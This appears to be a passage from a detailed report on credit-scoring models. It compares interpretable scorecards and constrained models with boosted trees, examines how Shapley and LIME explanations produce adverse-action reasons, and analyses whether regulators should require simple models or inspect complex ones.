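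Constraints also don't make a model smaller. Koklev's constrained models had between 200 and 1,500 trees. On the Give Me Some Credit data, which had only ten inputs, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees, each up to three tests deep, which allows at most 16,000 end values. The best constrained model had 500 trees, each up to nine tests deep, which allows at most 256,000. As with any boosted-tree model, the lender still needs a post hoc explanation to find the principal reasons for a decision.

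### Models built from readable parts

A lender that wants to see the whole calculation can use an additive model with learned curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a curve that the software fits to one input. A scorecard is a special case in which every curve is a short series of steps, and the lender can find its reasons in the same way, by comparing points.

The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, builds such curves from small trees. Each tree uses a single input, so the trees for utilisation add up to one curve that the lender can print. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), citing earlier work, describes it as about as accurate as XGBoost. That is plausible where inputs act mostly separately, but a purely additive model is no better than a scorecard at learning effects that depend on combinations of inputs.

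A developer can allow some combinations of inputs and keep the model readable. If each tree in a boosted model may use at most two inputs, the whole model can be drawn as one curve per input and one chart per pair. With 12 inputs there are 66 pairs, which a patient validator could inspect, but with 150 inputs there are 11,175, which is far too many.

Another approach is to add rules taken from trees to a logistic regression. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, describe a version called penalised logistic tree regression, which Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed in 2022. It draws yes-or-no conditions from decision trees and gives each one a weight in the regression:

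log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + Σ cₘrₘ

Each r is 1 if the applicant meets a condition, such as having a missed payment and less than three years of credit history, and 0 otherwise. If that condition has a weight of 0.6, meeting it multiplies the odds of default by about 1.8. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so rules that add little tend to drop out. Some US lenders already do something similar by hand. A regression that keeps 20 rules is readable, but one that keeps 500 is hardly easier to follow than boosted trees.

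Developers can constrain neural networks too. If every weight between an input and the output is zero or positive, and each unit's output rises with its input, then the predicted risk can only rise with that input. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe a small network of this type that a team including researchers at Duke University built. It sorts 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency or the age of accounts. Each group has its own small scorecard, which produces a probability of default, and the network combines the ten probabilities:

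r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and none of the α's may be negative. One group contains only an outside risk estimate, where a higher number means lower risk. Every applicant with a recorded estimate starts at −1.094 points. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768 points, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748 and below 64 another 0.782. An applicant with an estimate of 73 therefore gets 0.269 points, and one with 60 gets 1.799. Because no step may subtract points, a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk.

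Chen and colleagues pick reasons by taking the two groups that contribute most and then the two largest factors in each. For one example applicant, two of the four factors were an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less. Even a fully readable model can produce a clumsy list of reasons.

Equifax sells its neural network for credit scoring under the name NeuroDecision Technology. Chen and colleagues point out that both the method and the model are proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the network predicts, whether the reasons it produces are accurate, or whether it helps lenders explain their decisions, as Equifax claims.

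### A scorecard with an opaque correction

Kanziga and colleagues tried to keep a readable model and add accuracy only where it was needed. They were mainly interested in people with thin files, meaning little or no record of past borrowing. They fitted a logistic regression, trained boosted trees to predict its errors, and added a fraction of the predicted error back to the estimate:

final estimate = p + α × correction

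α = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4p(1 − p)

Here p is the regression's estimate, and the fraction α is largest when p is near 50%, where the estimate is least certain. The numbers in the formula were chosen for a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda.

| Test data | AUC of logistic regression | AUC of hybrid | AUC of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
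| East African survey | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| Thin-file group in the survey | 0.782 | 0.840 | 0.856 |

The hybrid closed about four-fifths of the accuracy gap for the thin-file group and all of it on the Taiwanese card data. But the thin-file result comes from the African models, which predicted whether someone had a bank account, not whether they would default. The researchers defined the thin-file group by education, phone access and formal employment, and only about 37 of its 1,559 members in the test had an account. The Taiwanese result is better evidence about lending, though it doesn't concern thin files.

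Much of the recovered accuracy also came through the opaque part. Kanziga and colleagues classed a decision as driven by machine learning if the regression's estimate was less than 70% of the sum of that estimate and the size of the correction. About 65% of the Taiwanese cases and 59% of the African ones met this condition. In the survey, the share was 68% among people with at most primary education and 36% among those with more. A lender using such a hybrid could end up giving its clearest explanations to its better-educated applicants.

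The measure is unreliable because, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge, the ratio depends on which outcome the model predicts. Suppose the regression puts an applicant's risk of default at 5% and the trees suggest a correction of 10 percentage points. The formula adds 3.1 points to the regression's estimate, so the ratio is 0.05 / 0.081, or about 0.61, and the decision counts as opaque. If the same model predicted repayment, the regression's estimate would be 95% and the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.981, or about 0.97, which counts as fully interpretable. A regulator would need to fix this before using the ratio as a legal threshold.

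### Is the trade-off a myth?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that lenders may not need the opaque part. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful characteristics, such as credit files. She argues that when such data is well prepared, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. A readable model also lets the analyst find mistakes in the data, correct them and fit the model again. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. In slides for a 2021 Philadelphia Fed conference, she went further and wrote that most methods are "equally accurate"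 on tabular data.

Her best-known evidence from lending is the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which used FICO's home-equity data. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) recall that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. That team, from Duke, won a recognition award for its model. In its announcement, FICO described the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable. It drew nearly the opposite lesson from the results, saying the winners from IBM, Duke and New York University had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

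The Duke team's model did predict well. Chen and colleagues compared it with other methods, using the original inputs and then the same inputs divided into bands:

| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, banded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Duke team's network | – | 0.806 |
| One large scorecard with the same constraints | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |

Dividing the inputs into bands, as scorecard developers have always done, raised the regression's AUC by 0.03. This supports Rudin's view that careful preparation can matter more than the choice of model. But XGBoost also gained 0.018 from the bands, which is odd because its trees choose their own thresholds. It may have been overfitting the unbanded data, in which case better tuning might have raised its score. The data set is also too small to rule out a gap of the size that larger studies have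 found. Another model in the comparison that respected the constraints had an AUC of 0.621, so interpretability alone does not guarantee accuracy.

The larger comparisons are the main difficulty for Rudin's argument in lending. Among millions of Polish borrowers, boosted trees beat regression even when both used the same 63 inputs. She could reply that the researchers didn't try hard enough to build a readable competitor, and an additive model with a few well-chosen combinations of inputs might well have closed some of the gap. Her point about repairing data is weaker, because a lender can use a readable model to find the errors and then fit boosted trees to the corrected data. She also concedes that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing effort to build, which is an obstacle for a bank with two modellers.

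The answer also depends on what counts as interpretable. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the inputs work together, to models that are only "forced to increase" as one input rises. Koklev's results suggest that she is largely right for big lenders if models with only that constraint count as interpretable. No comparison on millions of loans has yet shown a fully transparent model matching boosted trees. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. If a model made of 500 constrained trees qualified as interpretable, many lenders could comply by switching on a software setting, without making their models much easier to understand.

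## Are the reasons given for complex models accurate?

The reasons given for complex models are often accurate in a limited sense. The best methods identify inputs that did count against the applicant, but how those inputs are ranked depends on choices the applicant never sees. Lenders who use scorecards also choose what to compare the applicant with. With a complex model, however, an applicant can lose points for a combination of two factors, which makes it unclear which one was the reason.

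### How Shapley values become reasons

Lenders that use boosted trees usually find their reasons with a post hoc explanation, and many of these rely on Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In lending, it divides the gap between an applicant's score and the score of a comparison record, called the baseline, among the factors in the applicant's file:

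1. Start with the baseline, for example the record of an approved borrower.
2. Replace its factors one at a time with the applicant's values, and note how much the score changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes for each factor.

In symbols, the Shapley value of factor j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

In this formula, k is the number of factors, S is a set of factors already replaced, and |S| is the number of factors in that set. The sum runs over every set that leaves out j, and v(S) is the number of points lost by replacing the factors in S. The Shapley values always add up to the whole gap. On a scorecard, replacing a factor changes the score by the same number of points in any order, so its Shapley value is the difference between the baseline's points and the applicant's points for that factor.

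Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure of this kind for refusal notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it, according to Shanklin and colleagues. It first groups related inputs into factors an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then calculates a Shapley value for each factor and reports the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

The number of scores to calculate doubles with every added factor. Sudjianto and Burakov used six factors and compared each refused applicant with 50 approved ones. Each comparison required 64 scores, or 3,200 per refusal. With 150 separate inputs, a single comparison would require more than 10⁴⁵ scores, so software has to use shortcuts or approximations.

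### A penalty with two causes

A hypothetical lender refuses an applicant who is 50 points below the pass mark. The applicant loses 45 points for missed payments and 35 for recent inquiries. The model also subtracts 60 points from anyone with both a thin file and high card utilisation, but nothing from people with only one of these problems.

The lender could use either of two approved borrowers as the baseline. Both have a long credit history, no missed payments, no recent inquiries and the same score. Borrower A has low utilisation and borrower B has high utilisation.

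In the comparison with borrower A, each factor's effect depends on the order of replacement. If the lender switches to the thin file first, the score does not change, and the switch to high utilisation then lowers it by 60 points. In the opposite order, high utilisation has no effect and the thin file lowers the score by 60 points. Each factor therefore lowers the score by 30 points on average. Borrower B already has high utilisation, so in that comparison the thin file lowers the score by 60 points in every order.

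| Factor | Shapley value against borrower A | Shapley value against borrower B | Points regained by fixing this factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Recent inquiries | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Thin file | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| High utilisation | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | – |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries if the lender used borrower A, and the thin file and missed payments if it used borrower B. Neither notice would mention utilisation, although paying down the card would recover all 60 points and get the applicant approved. A thin file takes years to fix, and fixing only the missed payments or only the inquiries would not be enough for approval.

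Averaging over many approved borrowers still leaves a choice, because the result depends on the mix of borrowers. Suppose 70% of them resemble borrower A, 20% resemble borrower B, and 10% have a thin file and low utilisation. The thin file then gets 33 points and utilisation gets 27, but a different mix could reverse the order. Monotonicity constraints would not help, since this penalty already satisfies them.

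Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example and point out that if the utilisation figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. An alternative is to rank factors by how many points the applicant would regain by fixing each one alone. That works here but fails if the model deducts 60 points from anyone with one or both problems. An applicant with both would regain nothing by fixing only one, so this method would attribute no points to either factor. The Shapley values would again be 30 points for each factor.

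Grouping the inputs can also change the ranking. Suppose the 60-point penalty instead applies only when an applicant has a thin file, a high card balance and a low card limit. If the lender calculates a value for each input against a baseline with none of the three, each gets 20 points, so the two card inputs total 40 and rank above recent inquiries, which have 35. If it groups the card inputs first, the group gets 30 and ranks below recent inquiries. Sudjianto and Burakov favour replacing a card's balance, limit and utilisation together, because changing one alone can create a record that no real person could have. But the lender cannot tell from a large group value whether to report a high balance or a low limit.

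### Testing explanations without the right answers

Nobody can list the true reasons why a model with hundreds of interacting inputs rejected an applicant, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. Blattner, Stark and colleagues did this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), from a joint project of FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school. They used more than 600,000 US credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They defined default as a serious card delinquency, a card debt written off by the lender, or a bankruptcy within two years of opening the card.

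The researchers built four models:

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

The 0.051 gap between boosted trees and regression is wider than in the three large comparisons of accuracy. But the boosted trees had almost 15 times as many inputs, and the researchers prepared the data less thoroughly than a lender would.

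Seven companies that sell tools for explaining or managing models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They applied their tools to the researchers' models, and four also supplied their own models, with AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871. Five of the companies provided reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four versions of free software, making nine sets of reasons. Each tool had to list the four inputs that counted most against each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk was above 10%, the assumed limit for approval.

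The researchers then ran two tests. In the neighbour test, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused most of these neighbours too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four named inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random, and repeated the perturbation test with inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

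Four of the tools picked the inputs whose Shapley values counted most against the applicant. Three used LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the scores of the altered records. The table shows each group's average results, with changes in predicted risk in percentage points.

| Method | Neighbours approved: complex models | Neighbours approved: regression | Change in risk: complex models | Change in risk: regression |
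|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest adverse Shapley values | 4% | 9% | −4 | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 | −12 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 |

On the complex models, the four Shapley tools clearly found inputs that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. The remaining two tools also used Shapley values but ranked them by size and ignored their direction, so they could list an input that had helped the applicant. With the worse of these two, the complex models approved 24% of the neighbours. A lender using a respected method could therefore still get poor reasons because of one setting.

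The neighbour test can pass a tool that names the wrong input if that input is correlated with the right one. For example, if a model uses card balances but the tool names utilisation, the tool would still pass, because people with similar utilisation tend to have similar balances and the model would refuse most of them. The perturbation test is better at catching this mistake. For all four Shapley tools, changing the named inputs reduced predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did, but for LIME this was true in only 56% of tests on complex models.

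Even the good explanations accounted for little of the predicted risk. Changing all four inputs lowered the risk by about four percentage points on average, so an applicant with a predicted risk of 20% would still be at 16%, well above the limit. Only 13% of refused applicants would have been approved after the changes, or 15% with the best tool. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the hundreds of inputs in the complex models, each with a small effect. The notice duty is based on the assumption that a few factors matter much more than the rest. If 40 related inputs each add a little risk, even the most accurate list of four may leave out most of the explanation.

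The study's summary, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), therefore recommends combining related inputs into broader reasons. The researchers could not test that step because the credit bureau had required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. The good results apply to the inputs the tools selected and do not establish that the wording in an actual notice would be accurate.

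The study also tested whether tools could identify the inputs behind racial disparities in approvals, and those behind a model's overall behaviour when conditions change. Some tools did well at each, but none was best at every task in the study. Knowing which inputs matter does not always help a lender fix the model. Dropping the few inputs that the companies blamed most for the disparities reduced accuracy and barely improved fairness, while automated searches for alternative models found better combinations of the two.

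The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the project. JPMorgan Chase and the vendors stood to benefit from evidence that lenders can explain complex models. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge comments on a draft from Scott Lundberg, an inventor of SHAP, the most popular software for calculating Shapley values. These interests are a reason for some caution, but the researchers published poor results for several tools. They concealed which company produced which results, so a lender cannot use the study to avoid the vendors whose tools failed.

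### Why good tools give different reasons

An applicant might expect two reliable tools to give the same reasons for the same refusal by the same model. Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four inputs each pair of tools had in common:

| Tools compared | Shared inputs: regression | Shared inputs: complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest adverse Shapley values | 2.4 of 4 | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME | 1.1 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 |
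| All nine tools | 1.8 of 4 | 0.7 of 4 |

The four best tools all used the same basic method, yet on complex models they disagreed about more than half of the inputs. FinRegLab suggests that differences in software and comparison records may explain this, and lists the effect of the comparison records as a question for further research. One company also considered only some kinds of input.

The evidence only partly supports Blattner and colleagues' view that most of this disagreement is a matter of detail that disappears once related inputs are grouped. When they sorted inputs into 14 categories, such as utilisation or severe delinquency, the overlap among the best tools rose only from 1.8 to 2.25. It passed 3 only when they sorted inputs by type of loan, into four categories. A refused applicant would learn very little from a reason as broad as "credit cards".

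The reasons also depended on the model. When a tool explained the same refusals by two models, the reasons never overlapped by more than 30%. They could all be accurate, because two models can use different inputs to reach similar predictions. A person refused by two lenders might receive two truthful notices with few reasons in common, and neither would fully explain why they are a risky borrower.

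A further problem is that LIME alters records at random, so its explanation for the same applicant can change from one run to the next, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk. The paper also warns that a dishonest developer can make both LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods score artificial records that mix the values of different people. A developer could build a model that scores real applicants by one rule and these artificial records by another, so the explanation would describe a rule that the lender never applied to anyone.

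*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further and argues that post hoc methods leave an "irremovable information gap" between an explanation and the model's reasoning. The argument is strongest for methods like LIME, which approximate a complex model with a simple one. The approximation can be least accurate for minority groups with unusual combinations of risk factors, so some applicants may get worse explanations than others. The argument is weaker for Shapley values calculated exactly against a stated baseline, because the lender runs its actual model and gets a correct answer, though to a narrower question than the applicant would probably ask.

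Shanklin and colleagues found that the tests of explanations can conflict as well. They proved that three published tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The hypothetical refusal shows how this happens. Suppose the lender may give only one reason and uses borrower A as its baseline:

- **Remove the reason and see how much the score improves.** Removing the thin file recovers 60 points and removing the missed payments recovers 45, so the thin file is the better reason.
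- **Keep only the reason and see how much of the shortfall remains.** Missed payments alone cost 45 points and a thin file alone costs nothing, so missed payments are the better reason.

The same conflict appears in the FinRegLab and Stanford results. The perturbation test resembles the first of these approaches and the neighbour test resembles the second. On the regression, LIME did better than the Shapley tools in the perturbation test and worse in the neighbour test. A lender could therefore call its method "validated" by choosing the test that favoured it. Shanklin and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of test by what the explanation is for, since no single test is right for every purpose.

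### A lawful reason may not describe the calculation

In the hypothetical refusal, a notice that listed "thin file" and "high utilisation" as separate reasons would probably be lawful, since the model scored both and the lender does not have to explain how they affected the score. An applicant would naturally but wrongly conclude that each problem had lowered the score by itself.

FinRegLab gives a similar example, in which late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. It found that existing tools could not directly identify such combinations in the most complex models. But it warns that reporting them could mislead people. A borrower who read that their balance had mattered might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

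It is harder to determine which reasons are legally "principal". The lender may not omit a principal reason, but utilisation ties for last when reasons are ranked by Shapley value against borrower A and ties for first when they are ranked by how many points the applicant would regain. Shanklin and colleagues argue that nothing in the regulation requires lenders to rank reasons by their share of the score gap. The regulation does not clearly require ranking them by points regained either. In 2022, the CFPB told lenders to check the accuracy of methods used to explain complex models, but it did not specify a test, and it withdrew the statement in 2025.

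The difference between a lawful reason and the model's actual calculation matters for any requirement that models be understandable. A lender can calculate Shapley values only by running the model on altered records, without examining how it works inside, so it could send accurate notices for years without its staff discovering that the model penalises applicants with little credit history only when they are using much of their available credit. Such notices may be good enough for telling applicants which parts of their record to check, but they are much less useful to a bank that needs to know how its model will treat a new kind of borrower.

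Congress required reasons partly to prevent discrimination, but the reasons given for complex models may also be a poor safeguard against it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how post hoc methods can attribute a decision partly to a protected characteristic and partly to the inputs correlated with it. If a model relied on race and the method divided race's influence among race and ten correlated inputs, race might never appear among the top four reasons.

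Regulators could make it harder for lenders to pick convenient explanations by requiring each one to choose and record its baseline, groups of inputs and method in advance. An examiner with access to the model could then recompute any notice based on exact Shapley values, as with a scorecard. The examiner would still have to decide, with little help from the present rules, whether the recorded method identified the factors that mattered most.

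## Should regulators require simple models or inspect complex ones?

Inspecting complex models usually works better than banning them when the regulator can test a lender's model and knows what problem to look for. The case for requiring simple models is stronger when the regulator does not know where to look, when the lender can hide what it is doing, or when simple models predict almost as well.

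*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives the fullest analysis of this choice. It studies a regulator that oversees a lender with different aims. For example, the lender may want only accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants similar approval rates across racial groups. The regulator cannot fully understand a complex model, so it must either require a model it can understand or rely on a partial description of a complex one.

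### What the regulator sees and controls

The lender chooses a prediction function f, which turns an applicant's characteristics x into a predicted risk. The regulator sees only a summary of f, which is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few characteristics:

summary = the weights β that minimise E[(f(x) − x_S·β)²]

Here x_S stands for the few characteristics in the summary, and E is the average over applicants. The regulator announces the weights it wants the summary to have, and the lender may then use any model whose summary has those weights. If the lender cares only about accuracy, measured by squared error, its best choice is:

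f(x) = x_S·β_R + r(x)

Here β_R are the regulator's weights, and r(x) is the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary does not capture. The lender therefore complies with the regulator on everything the summary covers and follows its own preferences on the rest.

Alternatively, the regulator can allow only simple models, meaning weighted sums of a few characteristics. It can then see the whole model and dictate every weight, but it gives up any accuracy a more complex model would have added.

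The main theorem compares these policies. Write f_L for the lender's ideal model and f_R for the regulator's. The regulator does better by allowing complex models if and only if:

min E[(f_L − f_R − x_S·β)²] < min E[(f_R − x_T·β)²]

Each minimum is over the weights β, and x_T stands for the characteristics allowed in a simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary cannot capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model cannot capture. Requiring simple models is therefore best only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the regulator's disagreement with the lender.

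### General and targeted summaries

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess use credit lines secured on the borrower's home to illustrate the disagreement. Having one might suggest a lower risk of default in normal times but a higher risk in a downturn, when the regulator is most worried about defaults. In the hypothetical numbers below, the regulator wants the predicted risk to be 8 percentage points higher for anyone with a credit line. The four types of applicant are equally common, and a simple model or summary may use only one characteristic.

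| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model | Complex model, summary by missed payments | Complex model, summary by credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Credit line only | 2% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Missed payments only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Both | 12% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Average squared error for the regulator | 32 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

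A general summary uses the characteristics that best describe the model's average behaviour. In this example, it uses missed payments because they affect the lender's predictions more than credit lines do. The regulator can then correct the average predicted risk for people with and without missed payments, but the lender still treats a credit line as a good sign within each group. A simple model would therefore serve the regulator better.

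A targeted summary uses the characteristics that best describe the disagreement, in this case the credit line. With this summary, the regulator gets exactly the predictions it wants. It learns less about the model overall than it would from the general summary, but it learns what it needs to know about the disagreement.

If the regulator's concern is racial disparity, the best characteristics for the summary are those that predict an applicant's race, even if they say little about default. Suppose the regulator puts a penalty λ on the gap in average predicted repayment between majority and minority applicants. Its ideal prediction of repayment is then:

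f_R(x) = f_L(x) + λ × (m(x) − m̄) / (2m̄(1 − m̄))

Here m(x) is the chance that someone with that credit file belongs to the minority, and m̄ is the minority's share of all applicants. If m̄ is 20% and λ is 0.1, the regulator would add 9.4 percentage points to the predicted repayment of someone with a 50% chance of belonging to the minority, and subtract 3.1 points for someone with a 10% chance. The disagreement depends entirely on m(x), so a summary that captures m(x) well gives the regulator nearly everything it wants.

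A regulator and a lender can have different aims and still agree on a flexible model. If the regulator cares more than the lender about applicants with low incomes, but both want accurate predictions, a flexible model that predicts accurately for everyone suits both. A simple model has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for another, so the regulator and lender would disagree about its weights. This requires enough data for the flexible model to predict well for every group.

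### The test on credit card borrowers

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tried these policies on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The lender used boosted trees with 518 inputs to predict whether a borrower would default within two years, and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The simple models were linear regressions with five inputs, and each summary also used five characteristics.

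The first regulator wanted to reduce disparities between minority and other applicants. The lender's model did not use minority status, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A lower Brier score means more accurate predictions.

| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
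| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap, and the boosted trees still predicted better than either simple model. But the results table shows that the regulator's simple model also cut the gap by about 3.5 points, to 1.0 point, which is almost as good as the general summary. The paper's introduction understates this reduction, giving it as only 1.0 point. The regulator's simple model also left the smallest gap in predicted repayment, which would matter to borrowers if the lender set interest rates by predicted risk. The argument against simple models here is therefore mainly that they predict less accurately.

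The accuracy comparison also puts simple models at a disadvantage, because five inputs is far fewer than the 12 to 16 on a typical scorecard. A linear regression with all 518 inputs had a Brier score of 0.0959 and an AUC of 0.860, compared with an AUC of 0.867 for boosted trees. About 85% of the five-input model's loss of accuracy therefore came from having so few inputs, and only 15% from its simple form. Even a regression with a commercial credit score as its only input was more accurate than the five-input models, with a Brier score of 0.1031. The researchers report that their conclusions held with ten and twenty inputs, but they did not test a conventional scorecard with banded characteristics.

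Inspection also led to less accurate predictions. The targeted constraint raised the boosted trees' Brier score by 0.0097, nearly four times the difference between unconstrained boosted trees and the regression with 518 inputs. A lender might reasonably prefer an unconstrained regression to boosted trees under this constraint.

The second regulator cared only about accuracy in a downturn, while the lender gave accuracy in normal times a weight of 80% and accuracy in a downturn 20%. To represent the risk, the researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed that all of them would repay in normal times and default in a downturn. This assumption creates a clear conflict between the regulator and the lender, though it is too extreme to be a forecast.

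| Model | Brier score, normal times | Brier score, downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 0.0932 | 0.1778 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.1231 | 0.1564 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.1246 | 0.1555 |
| Simple model, lender's weights | 0.1044 | 0.1959 |
| Simple model, regulator's weights | 0.1333 | 0.1752 |

Both summaries gave the regulator better predictions in a downturn than any simple model did. They performed almost equally well, because the characteristics that predict default in general also identify most of the people at risk in a downturn. The effect on lending decisions was modest. The lender approved 64.8% of downturn defaulters with no constraint and 63.5% with the targeted summary.

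Blattner, Nelson and Spiess conclude that the lender and the regulator both gain from complex models with a suitable summary. But the lender gains only compared with a simple model whose weights the regulator has chosen. Under the lender's own 80/20 weighting, its error would be 0.131 with the targeted summary and 0.123 with a simple model it chose itself, so it would prefer the simple model.

In a downturn, the lender's own simple model did worse than its unconstrained boosted trees. A rule that requires a simple model but lets the lender choose the weights could therefore serve the regulator's aims less well than no rule. The theorem's simple-model policy gives the regulator more power than any US agency had, because the US rules never let supervisors dictate a scorecard's points.

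### If the regulator does not know where to look

A regulator that cannot locate the misalignment has to use a general summary. It would have lost little by doing so in the credit card data, but in the hypothetical example the general summary was much worse than a simple model. The regulator could not tell in advance which case applied.

Even the general summary requires a lot of knowledge. The researchers set its weights by training the regulator's ideal model on the same data as the lender's and then summarising that model. A real regulator would need the lender's records, a capable modelling team and a clear idea of what it wanted the lender to do differently. If it chose the wrong weights, it could force the lender to make worse predictions for no benefit.

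Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that a regulator start with limited information, namely how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how errors and outcomes differ between groups. A strong imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the firm could try to rebut. Error rates don't reveal how a model works, so firms could not easily object that publishing them would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system.

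In lending, this approach would catch some problems sooner than others. Gaps in approval rates are visible immediately. Wrongful refusals are much harder to count, because a lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A model that fails only in a downturn would have a normal error record until one came.

The theorem doesn't account for one advantage of simple models. Someone who reads a points table can notice a problem that nobody suspected, such as two extra points for men, while a summary can only reveal problems that affect the characteristics somebody chose to include.

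### If the disagreement is large

The theorem requires the part of the disagreement that the summary misses to be small, but the whole disagreement can be large. In the hypothetical example, a summary by credit line captures all of the disagreement, so it would work equally well if the regulator wanted to add 30 points of risk instead of 8.

When a summary misses something, the size of the disagreement matters a lot. With the summary by missed payments, the regulator's average squared error is a quarter of the square of the disagreement, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the error. If the regulator wanted to add only 2 points for a credit line, the error would be 1, compared with 5 for a simple model, so it should allow the complex model. Above about 3.3 points, it should require the simple one.

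### If the summary is not truthful

The analysis assumes that the summary correctly describes the model the lender uses. If the summary is false, the lender is effectively unconstrained. In the downturn test, the regulator's simple model would have been slightly better for the regulator than the lender's boosted trees (0.1752 against 0.1778). In the disparity test, the unconstrained trees were only marginally better for the regulator than the simple model. Inspection therefore loses almost all of its advantage if the lender can falsify the summary.

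Regulators can guard against this by calculating the summary themselves. A regression has one correct answer once the regulator fixes the characteristics and the sample of applicants, so it is easier to check than many explanations of individual decisions. But the regulator needs access to the actual model, and lenders may resist giving it. Cofone and Strandburg warn that firms can claim trade secrecy to hide choices that benefit them and harm the public.

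A lender could also meet a regulator's requirement with a truthful summary of its model, without changing its decisions. Suppose the regulator requires average predicted repayment to rise by two percentage points among applicants with low card limits, half of whom the lender already approves. The lender could add four points to the predictions for the approved half and approve nobody new. The theorem assumes that the lender values the accuracy of every prediction, and such a lender would not do this, but one that cared only about whom it approved might. The regulator could prevent it by summarising approvals instead of predictions. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess expect similar results if a regulator oversees decisions directly.

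### The best case for simplicity

If Rudin is right that readable models can usually match complex ones on data such as credit files, the right side of the theorem's condition is close to zero. In that case, a regulator should require simple models unless the regulator's summary captures almost all of the disagreement. The regression with 518 inputs partly supports her claim, though nobody could easily read all its weights.

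The strongest practical evidence concerns bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans to firms. A bank with lower estimates needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

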